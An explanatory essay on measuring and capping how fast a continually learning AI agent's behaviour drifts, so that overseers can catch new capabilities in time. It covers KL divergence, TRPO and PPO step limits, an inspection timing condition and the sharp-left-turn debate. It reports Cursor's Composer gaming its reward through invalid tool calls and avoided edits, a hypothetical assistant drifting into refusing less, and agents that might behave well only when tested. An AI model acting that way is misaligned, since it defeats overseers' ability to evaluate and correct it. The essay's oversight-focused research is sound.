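# Controlling how fast a learning agent's behaviour changes, so that people can intervene on new capabilities

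## What drift is and how it is measured

Developers have mostly trained an AI model, frozen it, tested the frozen copy and released that same copy to users. When an agent keeps learning after release, its behaviour drifts away from that of the version that passed the tests. One proposed safeguard is to control how fast it drifts, so that people can inspect, correct or stop the agent before a new ability becomes dangerous. This requires a way to measure drift.

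Composer, a coding assistant from the software company Cursor, is an agent of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains it by reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word-pieces a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Staff then test the new version for significant regressions and release it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

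The same process produced unintended habits. Cursor had been discarding training examples with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so these calls were never penalized. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

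Fazl Barez describes more serious cases than these in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), using an imaginary assistant called CodeBot. In its release tests, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Security researchers then use it for legitimate work, and it learns exploitation techniques from them. Other users push back when it refuses, many of them in good faith, and training on user satisfaction gradually makes it refuse less. Six months later, CodeBot's behaviour no longer matches its test report.

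### Policy, initial distribution, drift

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action or word, usually a probability distribution over the options. As a programmer types, the policy of Cursor's other learning model, Tab, determines whether it shows a suggested edit or nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the policy towards showing suggestions above that threshold and showing nothing below it. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

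Online learning is learning from experience as it arrives, while the agent acts. Cursor does this in batches, and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version) of its Tab model and gather the data for the next step. The initial distribution is the agent's policy when online learning begins, normally the version that testers examined. Drift is the distance between the current policy and that initial distribution. The drift rate is the change in drift per update, per unit of experience or per day. An agent can drift slowly by one of these measures and quickly by another, as the section on speed below explains.

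### KL divergence on a policy with two actions

The usual yardstick for drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In a single situation, for a current policy π and an initial policy π₀, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) ln [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

Drift can be measured by dividing each action's probability under the current policy by its probability under the earlier one, taking the logarithm of each ratio, and averaging the logarithms, weighted by the current policy's probabilities. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. The result is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies agree.

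Suppose that in some situation Tab shows a suggestion half the time before learning and one time in ten afterward. The drift is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats. The results differ because KL is not symmetric, so a drift figure means little unless the reader knows which policy was measured against which.

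The two directions of KL divergence differ more when behaviour is new. If an action's probability rises from one in a thousand to one half, KL(π ‖ π₀) is 2.76 nats, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) is only 0.69. If the initial policy had given the action zero probability, KL(π ‖ π₀) would be infinite and KL(π₀ ‖ π) would still be about 0.69. KL(π ‖ π₀) is therefore highly sensitive to what an agent has begun to do, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) is highly sensitive to what it has stopped doing. For a safeguard aimed at new capabilities, KL(π ‖ π₀) looks like the better choice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which deals with language models trained against a learned reward, uses KL(π ‖ π₀). *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a study of what models forget during training, uses KL(π₀ ‖ π).

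No one can sum over every text a language model might write, so researchers estimate KL from samples. The plain average of the log ratios is noisy and can be negative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* instead averages half the squared log ratio, which is never negative. This estimate is accurate for small shifts but less accurate for large ones. In the Tab example, it gives about 0.285 nats, while the exact value is 0.368.

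A policy also has a separate distribution for every situation, so a single figure for drift is an average that can depend heavily on which situations are included. Suppose the jump from one in a thousand to one half occurs in only one out of a thousand situations in ordinary traffic, and nothing else changes. Average drift over that traffic is 0.0028 nats. An agent that moved every fifty-fifty choice to about 53.7% against 46.3% would have the same average, even though the first agent has acquired a marked new habit in a rare situation and the second has barely changed anywhere.

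How well KL predicts forgetting varies between studies. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured KL from the base model on the new task alone and found that it predicted how much skill a model lost on older tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the fit as R² = 0.96 and calls the result surprising because the measurement doesn't use the old tasks. *Retaining by Doing* estimated KL on 100 evaluation examples and found a correlation with forgetting of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which for a straight-line fit means an R² of about 0.27. In some of its comparisons, models with a larger KL did not forget more. KL may well be a good gauge of forgetting in some settings and a mediocre one in others, and neither study examined the gain of dangerous skills.

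Distance between weights is a different quantity from change in behaviour. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT in which a large AI model, GPT-6 Astra, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A count of edited weights is a crude measure, but the result shows that editing a small fraction of a network's weights can change its behaviour a great deal. Conversely, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

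### Where the learning is kept

An agent can also change while its weights stay the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts systems by where adaptation happens.

| Level | What adapts | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | A model that treats each query independently |
| In-context | The contents of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes account of earlier turns |
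| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, an agent's skill files |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the agent's own architecture | Across sessions | Retraining on experience in use |

One system can combine several of these. Learning in a store or in weights can also run separately for each user, so a single release becomes many agents that drift differently.

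Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system as having an internal state z, which may include its memories and previous inputs as well as its weights, and drawing its answer to an input x from a distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value z₀. Drift can then be written as the KL divergence of p(· | z, x) from p(· | z₀, x), averaged over inputs. This definition covers even an agent that learns only by taking notes. Barez reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The wider usage, which covers lasting adaptation through either stored memories or changed weights, is better for studying drift, since either can make an agent behave differently from how it did when tested.

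Pacchiardi and colleagues also separate capabilities, meaning what a system can potentially do, from propensities, meaning what it tends to do under given conditions. CodeBot's new knowledge of exploits is a capability, while its weaker habit of refusing is a propensity. Training on one propensity can shift another that seems unrelated. In their example, developers rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" conversational style and found that it mentioned goblins more often. They distinguish capabilities and propensities from the facts a system has stored, such as a memorised access key, and from what its tools and permissions allow it to do.

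KL divergence measured on ordinary requests mostly reflects changes in an agent's propensities (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities (what it can do). A coding agent could learn to write working exploits but still refuse to write them, and its answers to ordinary requests would barely change. An agent that became chattier would show substantial drift without gaining any new capability. Low drift on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence that an agent has gained no dangerous capability, and testers have to probe for such capabilities directly.

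### Distance, speed and step size

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on language-model agents, calls updates unbounded when the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint tested before deployment, and bounded when it cannot drift beyond a set distance. The essay treats boundedness as a spectrum, separate from whether people can read the updates. They can read plain-text notes, but mostly not changed weights. Barez proposes "drift bounds", a regulatory rule under which a deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and too much drift triggers re-evaluation. He adds that none of his proposals is fully developed. A working rule would have to specify the direction of the KL divergence, the situations to average over and the threshold.

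A bound of this sort limits how far the agent's behaviour may drift, but not how fast. Without a speed limit as well, the agent could reach the bound in one update, before anyone had a chance to look. A speed limit alone would still let the behaviour drift any distance, given enough time.

Step size is a different quantity, and capping it is not the same as capping speed. Suppose each update changes Tab's chance of showing a suggestion by one percentage point, starting from 50%. Each new policy is then about 0.0002 nats from the one before. Ten updates in the same direction bring the chance to 60% and the drift from the starting policy to 0.020 nats, a hundred times the drift after one update. Ten updates of the same size that alternate up and down bring the drift back to zero.

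Language models show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL distance from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and a scoring model picks one, the distance grew only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL to achieve its gains, and the study concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of how much optimisation a policy has undergone.

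The speed of drift per day also depends on how often the model is updated. A cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Cursor's Tab, so Cursor could update it 12 to 16 times a day. Composer's cycle takes five hours, which allows four or five updates a day. With the same cap on each step, halving the cycle allows twice as many steps before the next morning's inspection.

*CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward signals for training robots, uses a learning algorithm that tunes itself to a fixed KL per update, so that policies trained on different rewards change at a similar rate. It separately measures how far each finished policy is from the initial one. The final distances were close, but the outcomes differed in ways that distance did not explain, so two agents can drift about equally far at a similar rate and still behave quite differently.

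Testers need to run the same test at several points in time to measure how fast an agent gains a capability, rather than how fast it drifts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing a capability before the agent acquires it, immediately afterwards, and again after a controlled update. With only a single score at the end of a long history, testers can tell that the agent can use what it learned, but not when the benefit appeared or whether it disappeared and returned.

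### What is in use in late 2026

In-context learning and memory features are widely used, and most current research concerns these or similar methods. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field largely treats continual learning for language models as a problem of managing context. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also finds that the subject has expanded beyond its classical form, in which researchers trained a network's weights on one task after another and tried to keep it from forgetting.

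Pacchiardi and colleagues list weight changes after deployment as still under research, which is now a little too cautious. Composer's weights change several times a day, but Cursor tests each version before release, so Composer is a borderline case under a definition that excludes ordinary new versions. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that automatically retrains open models on feedback from a customer's product. It also reports that the legal and financial AI companies Harvey and Rogo use the platform to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders insist that a person keep control of the training.

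Models that edit their own weights remain experimental. The Rio Times covers a November 2026 preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them without a training run. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

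## The argument that slow, halting gains give people time to act

When an agent's gains do accumulate, people have to notice a dangerous ability and act on it before it grows too far. Norbert Wiener (1960) described this timing problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, when learning machines could do little more than play games. The checkers programs of his day could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but thought they might understand it too late. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

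Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to develop as fast as the machines' performance. He was asking for faster understanding, but a limit on the speed of learning serves the same aim by slowing the machine.

### Five premises

The case for slow gains has five premises:

1. A new capability appears first in a weak form.
2. People can see the weak form.
3. People can respond by correcting the agent, stopping it or restoring an earlier checkpoint.
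4. The response takes less time than the capability needs to become dangerous.
5. People can set the rate at which the capability grows.

If people can set how fast an agent's behaviour changes, they can choose a rate that leaves enough time to respond to new capabilities. However, a low rate does not guarantee that weak forms of a capability appear first, that testers will recognise them, or that anyone knows how to correct them.

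OpenAI has made a claim about its successive models that resembles the premise about weak forms. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company describes the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This claim is about separate releases, and an agent that learns between tests could still make a large gain before the next test. The experiments on capability jumps, discussed below, are better evidence on whether it would.

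People can notice a weak form of a capability only if they have a test for it and the agent shows what it can do, so the evidence on hidden capabilities matters here. An off switch is of little use if people don't have the information to know when to press it. Wiener compared people who lack such information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position.

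Watching an agent is also hard work. In intervention-based learning, a person watches an agent act, takes over when it is about to fail, and then hands back control. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) notes that this requires an expert who watches all the time and reacts quickly, although human reactions are always somewhat delayed. The work may also be exhausting, since no one knows in advance how many corrections the agent will need. An overseer of slowly growing capabilities has days rather than seconds to react, but must still stay attentive through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

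Developers can control the rate of change by capping each update, penalising drift from a reference model, requiring the agent to ask permission, or scheduling pauses. The training method also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards solutions close to the original model in KL divergence, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) can end up arbitrarily far away.

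Developers don't always want a model's behaviour to change slowly, though. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. Such limits are now returning in the training of models that use tools, but they restrict drift from the policy that produced the current training data rather than from a fixed reference model. All these methods limit drift, but they may not control how fast capabilities grow.

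### A timing condition

Suppose testers score one dangerous capability in points. They raise an alert when the score reaches a set level, and serious harm becomes possible at a margin of M points above that level. The agent gains v points a day, testers inspect it every T days, and people take L days to respond to an alert.

In the worst case, the agent crosses the alert level just after an inspection. It gains vT points before the next inspection reveals this, and another vL points while people decide what to do and do it. It may also make a sudden jump of up to J points along the way. People finish in time only if

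v(T + L) + J < M

With a margin of 10 points, weekly inspections and a response time of 14 days, growth can continue for up to 21 days before people's response is complete. At 0.3 points a day, steady growth uses 0.3 × 21 = 6.3 points, so people can tolerate a jump of up to 3.7 points. At 0.6 points a day, steady growth uses 12.6 points and the condition fails even without a jump. If there are no jumps, the highest safe speed is just under 10/21, or about 0.48 points a day.

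More frequent inspections help if the agent improves slowly enough. At 0.6 points a day, daily inspections would bring the total down to 9 points and leave room for a jump of up to 1 point. Above about 0.71 points a day, the agent gains more than 10 points during the two-week response alone, so even continuous inspection would not be enough and people would have to respond faster.

The model is illustrative, with invented numbers, and real capabilities rarely fit on a single scale. It also allows for only one jump, although 21 days contain three weekly inspection intervals. At 0.3 points a day, one 3-point jump is safe, but two would bring the total to 12.3 points.

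The margin can also shrink while people are responding. Barez argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper that a model's safety training sits in the same weights as its skills, with nothing to keep them separate, so a model that learns aggressively in use might gradually overwrite the patterns that made it safe. Suppose this lowered the level at which serious harm becomes possible by 0.1 points a day. For an agent gaining 0.3 points a day, the gap would then shrink by 0.4 points a day, or 8.4 points in 21 days, and the tolerable jump would fall from 3.7 points to 1.6.

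### Slow learning and halting learning

A developer could instead stop the agent's learning at each inspection and restart it only when someone approves. The agent then gains no capability while people respond, so L drops out and the condition becomes vT + J < M. J remains because the agent can still jump between two inspections, no matter how long learning then pauses.

| Speed while learning | During the response | Points used by steady growth | Largest tolerable jump |
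|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a day | Learning continues | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 a day | Learning stops | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.6 a day | Learning continues | 12.6 | None |
| 0.6 a day | Learning stops | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Halting makes a speed of 0.6 points a day workable with the same weekly inspections. It also lets people take as long as they need over a difficult case, but the agent doesn't learn while they do. If every review took two weeks, the agent would learn on seven days out of every 21, so its average speed would be a third of its speed while learning. If reviews took six months, it would learn less than 4% of the time, and the developer would be under heavy pressure to cut them short.

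Pausing an agent's learning leaves its existing capabilities in place. If, between two inspections, the agent becomes capable of causing harm, it can still do damage during the pause unless people also restrict its actions.

An agent's average speed is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe. Suppose one agent gains 0.3 points every day, while another gains nothing for six weeks and then 12.6 points in a single update. Both average 0.3 points a day. The steady agent meets the condition, but the other could go from just below the alert level to well past the harm level between two inspections, even if it stopped at each one. Its developer would have to limit the size of each step or test every update before the agent acts on it.

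A speed limit can also slow corrections. If an agent gains 6.3 points over 21 days, at 0.3 points a day, training the ability away at the same rate would take another 21 days. The developer can avoid this delay by restoring an earlier checkpoint or by exempting corrective training from the limit.

### Alignment as feedback control

In a February 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that keeping a self-improving AI aligned with what people want is a problem of feedback control. A controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target called the set-point, and acts to reduce the difference.

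Millidge illustrates this with a spacecraft bound for Mars. Engineers give it sensors and thrusters and correct its path on the way, because however carefully they set the launch angle, turbulence and small variations in thrust would put it millions of kilometres off course. Millidge thinks much of alignment theory has focused on the equivalent of the launch angle. Theorists have assumed that developers must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts to improve itself, and have understandably found this close to hopeless.

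Feedback makes a system less sensitive to its starting point, and a controller needs only a rough model of what it controls. A simple thermostat can keep a room at the right temperature even though heat moves through it in complicated ways. Millidge infers that fairly simple systems might be able to control much more capable ones. This works best when deviations are small, because even a complicated system tends to respond to corrections in a simple way near its set-point. A large capability jump could carry an agent out of that region before the controller acts.

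For an AI, the sensors would include evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and tools for interpreting a network's internal activity. The thrusters would include further training, direct edits to the model, and steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. People would also need to define the set-point precisely enough to measure deviations from it, and their corrections would have to move the agent in the intended direction. Millidge observes that control cannot work if turning a dial marked "go left" makes the agent go right.

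Long delays can make a system uncontrollable. Suppose an agent like CodeBot refuses 8 percentage points fewer requests than its developer intends, and staff correct half of the measured gap in each round of training. With current measurements, the gap shrinks to 4 points, then 2, then 1. With measurements that are three rounds old, staff keep correcting a gap that has already closed. The agent's refusal rate swings to 10 points too high, then 12 points too low, and the swings keep growing. If staff corrected only a quarter of the measured gap each time, the swings would die away, but the rate would settle slowly.

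*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a similar problem in agents that learn from a person's corrections. If a correction is slow to affect the agent's behaviour, the person must keep correcting unwanted actions for much longer, and training can become unstable. The work identifies this problem in DAgger, a method in which corrections reach the policy in a separate, later stage.

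Controllers can partly compensate for delay by responding to how fast a deviation is changing as well as to its size. A more direct remedy with an AI is to pause it after each round of self-improvement, test it, and correct it before the next. Millidge adds that if a round takes weeks or months, people should be able to take part directly even without a pause.

Noisy measurement also uses up the margin above the alert level. If a test can understate a capability by 2 points, the agent can be 2 points past the alert level before anyone knows. Testers can reduce the error by averaging several tests, but the average lags behind a rising score. If each test has an independent error of about 2 points, the average of three weekly tests has an error of about 1.2 points. For an agent gaining 0.3 points a day, that average also lags by 2.1 points, so it is worse than the latest test alone. At 0.1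 points a day, the lag is only 0.7 points and averaging helps slightly. Slower learning can therefore allow more accurate measurement as well as more time to act.

*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a software controller that decides when to intervene in an agent's training runs. A shorter window of past data tracks the changing agent more closely but gives noisier estimates. The paper's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the average change per step in the value of intervening, caused by the agent's updates, tends to zero. An agent that kept changing at a constant rate would not meet this assumption, however low the rate. A safety margin does not require such a strict guarantee, because overseers can tolerate a constant error if it is small enough. The analysis does not involve human overseers.

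Millidge argues by analogy, and he recommends trying the approach on weaker systems and toy models first. The analogy is weakest for sensors, because a capable agent, unlike a spacecraft, might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Millidge partly avoids this problem by starting with a model that is already well aligned, which he expects to help its controllers or at least not work against them. Feedback then makes the exact initial values less important, but they still have to be good enough for the agent to accept correction.

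### Learning that opens new domains

An agent might also learn to operate in fields where its overseers' tests and corrections no longer work, a worry known as the "sharp left turn". Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, predicted in 2022 that some AI would eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment would not generalise along with its abilities. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews the debate and recasts the worry as one about autonomous learning.

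Byrnes describes a learner that generates ideas, selects the good ones, and keeps building on them without limit. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Failed predictions and plans correct such a learner's factual mistakes, but nothing comparable corrects its values, and each discovery gives it options that its training never covered.

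Byrnes illustrates this by imagining a demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. She tested them in Africa at the time, and they reliably passed on their genes. When she came back today, she found them using contraception and playing video games. Their innate drives were the same, but they had invented new ways to satisfy them.

Learning of this kind would make the timing condition harder to meet in two ways. The learning might speed up. An agent that starts by gaining 0.3 points a day and doubles that rate every two weeks gains about 11 points in 21 days, which is more than the 10-point margin. Testers might also have no score to watch, because they can't write a test for a capability nobody has thought of.

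A commenter on Byrnes's review argued that capabilities should grow fairly smoothly, because each improvement takes a large increase in computing power, and that developers could learn from each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes answered that autonomous learning is a separate route to new capabilities. Over the past 100,000 years, people went from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons with basically the same brains. A limit on the computing power used to build a model would therefore not stop it from improving in use, so developers would have to limit the online learning itself.

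The main reply to Byrnes, which he takes seriously, is that developers can supervise their agents. Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, but developers can check on theirs far more often. Millidge and the researcher Quintin Pope also argue that alignment may generalise further than capabilities, because knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one. An agent that had learned people's preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do, and could ask when unsure.

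*Research Agenda: Supervising AIs Improving AIs* replies more narrowly that a new architecture might require some annoying tuning but seems unlikely to make reinforcement learning from human feedback suddenly useless. It proposes to test this by combining recent capability advances with alignment techniques and recording how much extra work it takes to make them compatible. These tests would cover changes that developers make to a system, but would provide less evidence about an agent that changes itself through what it learns.

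Byrnes remains mostly pessimistic. He wrote that people could keep up with the AI models of early 2025 because people still did most of the selecting and accumulating, and he expects this to end. Cursor's Composer, for example, still relies on its users' reactions for selecting. An agent that could reliably judge its own work would not need to wait for them.

Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years, but he expects people to squander the time. If they did, even a slow agent would eventually pass the harm level, because L would have no upper limit. Halting is a better safeguard against neglect, since learning resumes only when someone approves it. But reviewers need a standard to judge by, and people may not yet have one in a field that the agent itself has opened up.

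## Limiting how far one update can move the agent

The case for slow capability gains assumes that people can control how fast an agent changes. The most direct way is to limit each update, and reinforcement learning already has several methods for this. Researchers designed them to keep training stable, not to give overseers time to intervene. Training can become unstable because an agent gathers its own data, so after one bad update it collects worse data for the next, and it may never recover.

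### The learning rate

In its simplest form, an update is

θ_new = θ_old + αg

Here θ is the network's weights, α is the learning rate, and g is the gradient, which points in the direction where expected reward rises fastest and is longer where the rise is steeper. The learning rate sets only the ratio of the step to the gradient, so a longer gradient gives a bigger step. Developers often cap the gradient's length as well, which under this rule limits how far one update can move the weights.

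The same movement in the weights can change behaviour by very different amounts. Suppose a robot draws the force of each push from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an update shifts the mean by d. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is d²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005 nats when σ is 1, but 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1. Policies often become less variable as they learn, so a learning rate that causes small changes in behaviour at first can cause large ones later.

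### The natural gradient

The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring the step in terms of behaviour:

θ_new = θ_old + αF⁻¹g

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the KL divergence between the old and new policies rises as the weights change. For a small step Δθ, this divergence is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F shortens the step in directions where behaviour is sensitive to the weights.

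In the robot example, F is 1/σ². If the gradient is 1 and α is 0.1, the ordinary update moves the mean by 0.1 whatever σ is. The natural gradient update moves it by 0.1 when σ is 1, but by only 0.001 when σ is 0.1. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) notes that this slowing is useful when a policy needs to keep some variety.

With a fixed α, the size of the change in behaviour still varies, from 0.005 nats in one of these cases to 0.00005 in the other. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) describes a stricter form of the method, in which every step aims for the same KL divergence. To aim for δ nats, the developer recalculates α at each update as √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g).

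Even then, the step can miss its target, because the formula for KL divergence is accurate only near the current policy. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) makes this limit explicit. If an update cuts the robot's σ by a tenth, the formula gives 0.010 nats and the true value is 0.012. If it halves σ, the formula gives 0.25 nats and the true value is 0.81.

F is also too large to compute in full for a big network, so developers estimate it. One shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the training data in place of the model's own outputs. According to *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019), the empirical Fisher matches F if the data follow the same distribution as the model's outputs. This may not be true for an agent learning from people's examples.

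### The KL constraint in TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put an explicit limit on the change in behaviour. Their method, TRPO, solves this problem at each update:

maximise E[ (π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A ]  subject to  E[ KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) ] ≤ δ

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and π_old is the policy just before the update. A is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the old policy's average in that situation. The method keeps the average KL divergence per update at or below δ, which the researchers set to 0.01 in all their experiments.

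"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) aims for an agent whose expected reward never falls from one update to the next. The paper proves this for an idealised method that subtracts a penalty from each update's predicted gain. The penalty is the largest KL divergence in any situation, multiplied by C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage and γ is the weight on future reward. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, C is 39,600. An update that changed behaviour by 0.01 nats in any one situation would then need a predicted gain of 396, but the largest possible is 100. The penalty therefore keeps steps too small to be practical, so TRPO uses the looser constraint and gives up the strict guarantee.

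The constraint helped with training. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO, which uses it, with a natural gradient method that had a fixed, tuned step size. Both methods did well on the two easier control tasks, but simulated robots learned to hop and walk forward only with TRPO.

The limit is an incomplete safeguard because it applies to an average over situations. Capping each situation separately would require too many constraints. If all the allowed change falls on one situation in a thousand, behaviour there can move by 10 nats, enough to take an action from a probability of 0.1% to more than 99.99% in a single update. TRPO also estimates the average from samples rather than computing it exactly. The average covers only situations that the old policy visited, so it excludes any that the agent first reaches after the update.

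TRPO also measures KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is less sensitive to new behaviour than the reverse. With a limit of 0.01 nats, an action with a probability of 0.1% can become about 13 times as likely. The same limit on the reverse divergence would let it become only about 8 times as likely.

### The clipped ratio in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaces TRPO's constraint with a simpler rule. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated gradient steps on the same batch of data often caused destructively large changes. They defined the ratio r = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) and had the agent maximise

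E[ min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ) ]

In this formula ε, typically 0.2, sets the width of the allowed range. At that value, the clip function replaces any ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. If an action had a probability of 10%, the agent gains nothing further from raising it above 12% when the action is good, or from lowering it below 8% when the action is bad.

Clipping greatly improved PPO's scores on seven simulated robot tasks. The scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. Without clipping or any penalty, it averaged −0.39, because one robot did much worse than random. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO's purpose as stabilising training.

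PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range, but gradient steps for other actions can still push it out, because all actions depend on the same weights. PPO also sets no limit on the total change in behaviour. In one example from Schulman and colleagues, the first update moved a hopping robot's policy by about 0.02 nats, twice TRPO's limit.

Developers of language models usually compute the ratio separately for each token, and the ratios multiply over a whole answer. If each of an answer's 100 tokens becomes 1.2 times as likely, the answer becomes about 83 million times as likely. Its probability could rise from one in a billion to about 8% in one update, even though every token's ratio stays within the range.

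Schulman and colleagues also tested a version that penalises KL divergence between the old and new policies, and adjusts the penalty's weight to keep the divergence near a target. The weight doubles if an update produces a divergence more than 1.5 times the target, and halves if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. They occasionally saw updates miss the target by a wide margin, but the weight soon adjusted. The new weight applies only from the next update, so the agent keeps any oversized change it has already made.

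### Small steps add up

After every update, TRPO and PPO take the new policy as the next π_old. Neither method keeps a record of the agent's initial policy, so limiting each update does not limit the total change over many updates.

Suppose a policy is a normal distribution with variance 1, and each update shifts its mean enough to produce a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the previous policy. A shift of size d produces a divergence of d²/2, so each shift is √0.02, or about 0.14. After 100 shifts in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the divergence from the original policy is 100 nats, so the agent almost never does anything the original policy was likely to do.

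If each shift instead goes up or down at random, most of the movement cancels. The squared distance averages 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the drift averages 1 nat. About 6% of such runs still end 4 nats or more from the start.

After n equal steps of δ nats each, the policy is n²δ nats from its start if the steps all go in the same direction, and about nδ nats away on average if their directions are random. Training on a steady reward tends to push the policy in a consistent direction, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found roughly quadratic growth in language models, which fits the straight-line case better. To keep this simple policy within 1 nat of its start after 100 updates, even in the worst case, a developer would have to limit each update to 0.0001 nats.

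The changes allowed by PPO's range compound in a similar way. Even if every update stayed within the range, an action that became 1.2 times as likely each time would go from a probability of 0.1% to about 49% in 34 updates. That would take about a week at one update every five hours, as with Cursor's Composer, or a little over two days at Tab's fastest cycle of 1.5 hours.

When all the steps point the same way, the drift per day grows faster than the number of updates. With steps of 0.01 nats, five updates a day produce a drift of 0.25 nats after the first day, while 16 produce 2.56 nats. A developer who switched from five to 16 would have to cut each step to about 0.001 nats to keep the first day's drift the same. Faster hardware can increase the daily drift without anyone changing the learning algorithm's settings.

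Daily drift is also uneven when an agent moves steadily, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. At five 0.01-nat updates a day, total drift is 0.25 nats after one day but 1 nat after two. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives a more convenient measure for small steps, the square root of twice the KL divergence. Each 0.01-nat step has a length of about 0.14 in this measure, and the lengths of steps in a straight line add up. An overseer who wanted a steady pace could set a daily allowance in these units and divide it among the day's updates.

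### Policy drift in a long-horizon agent

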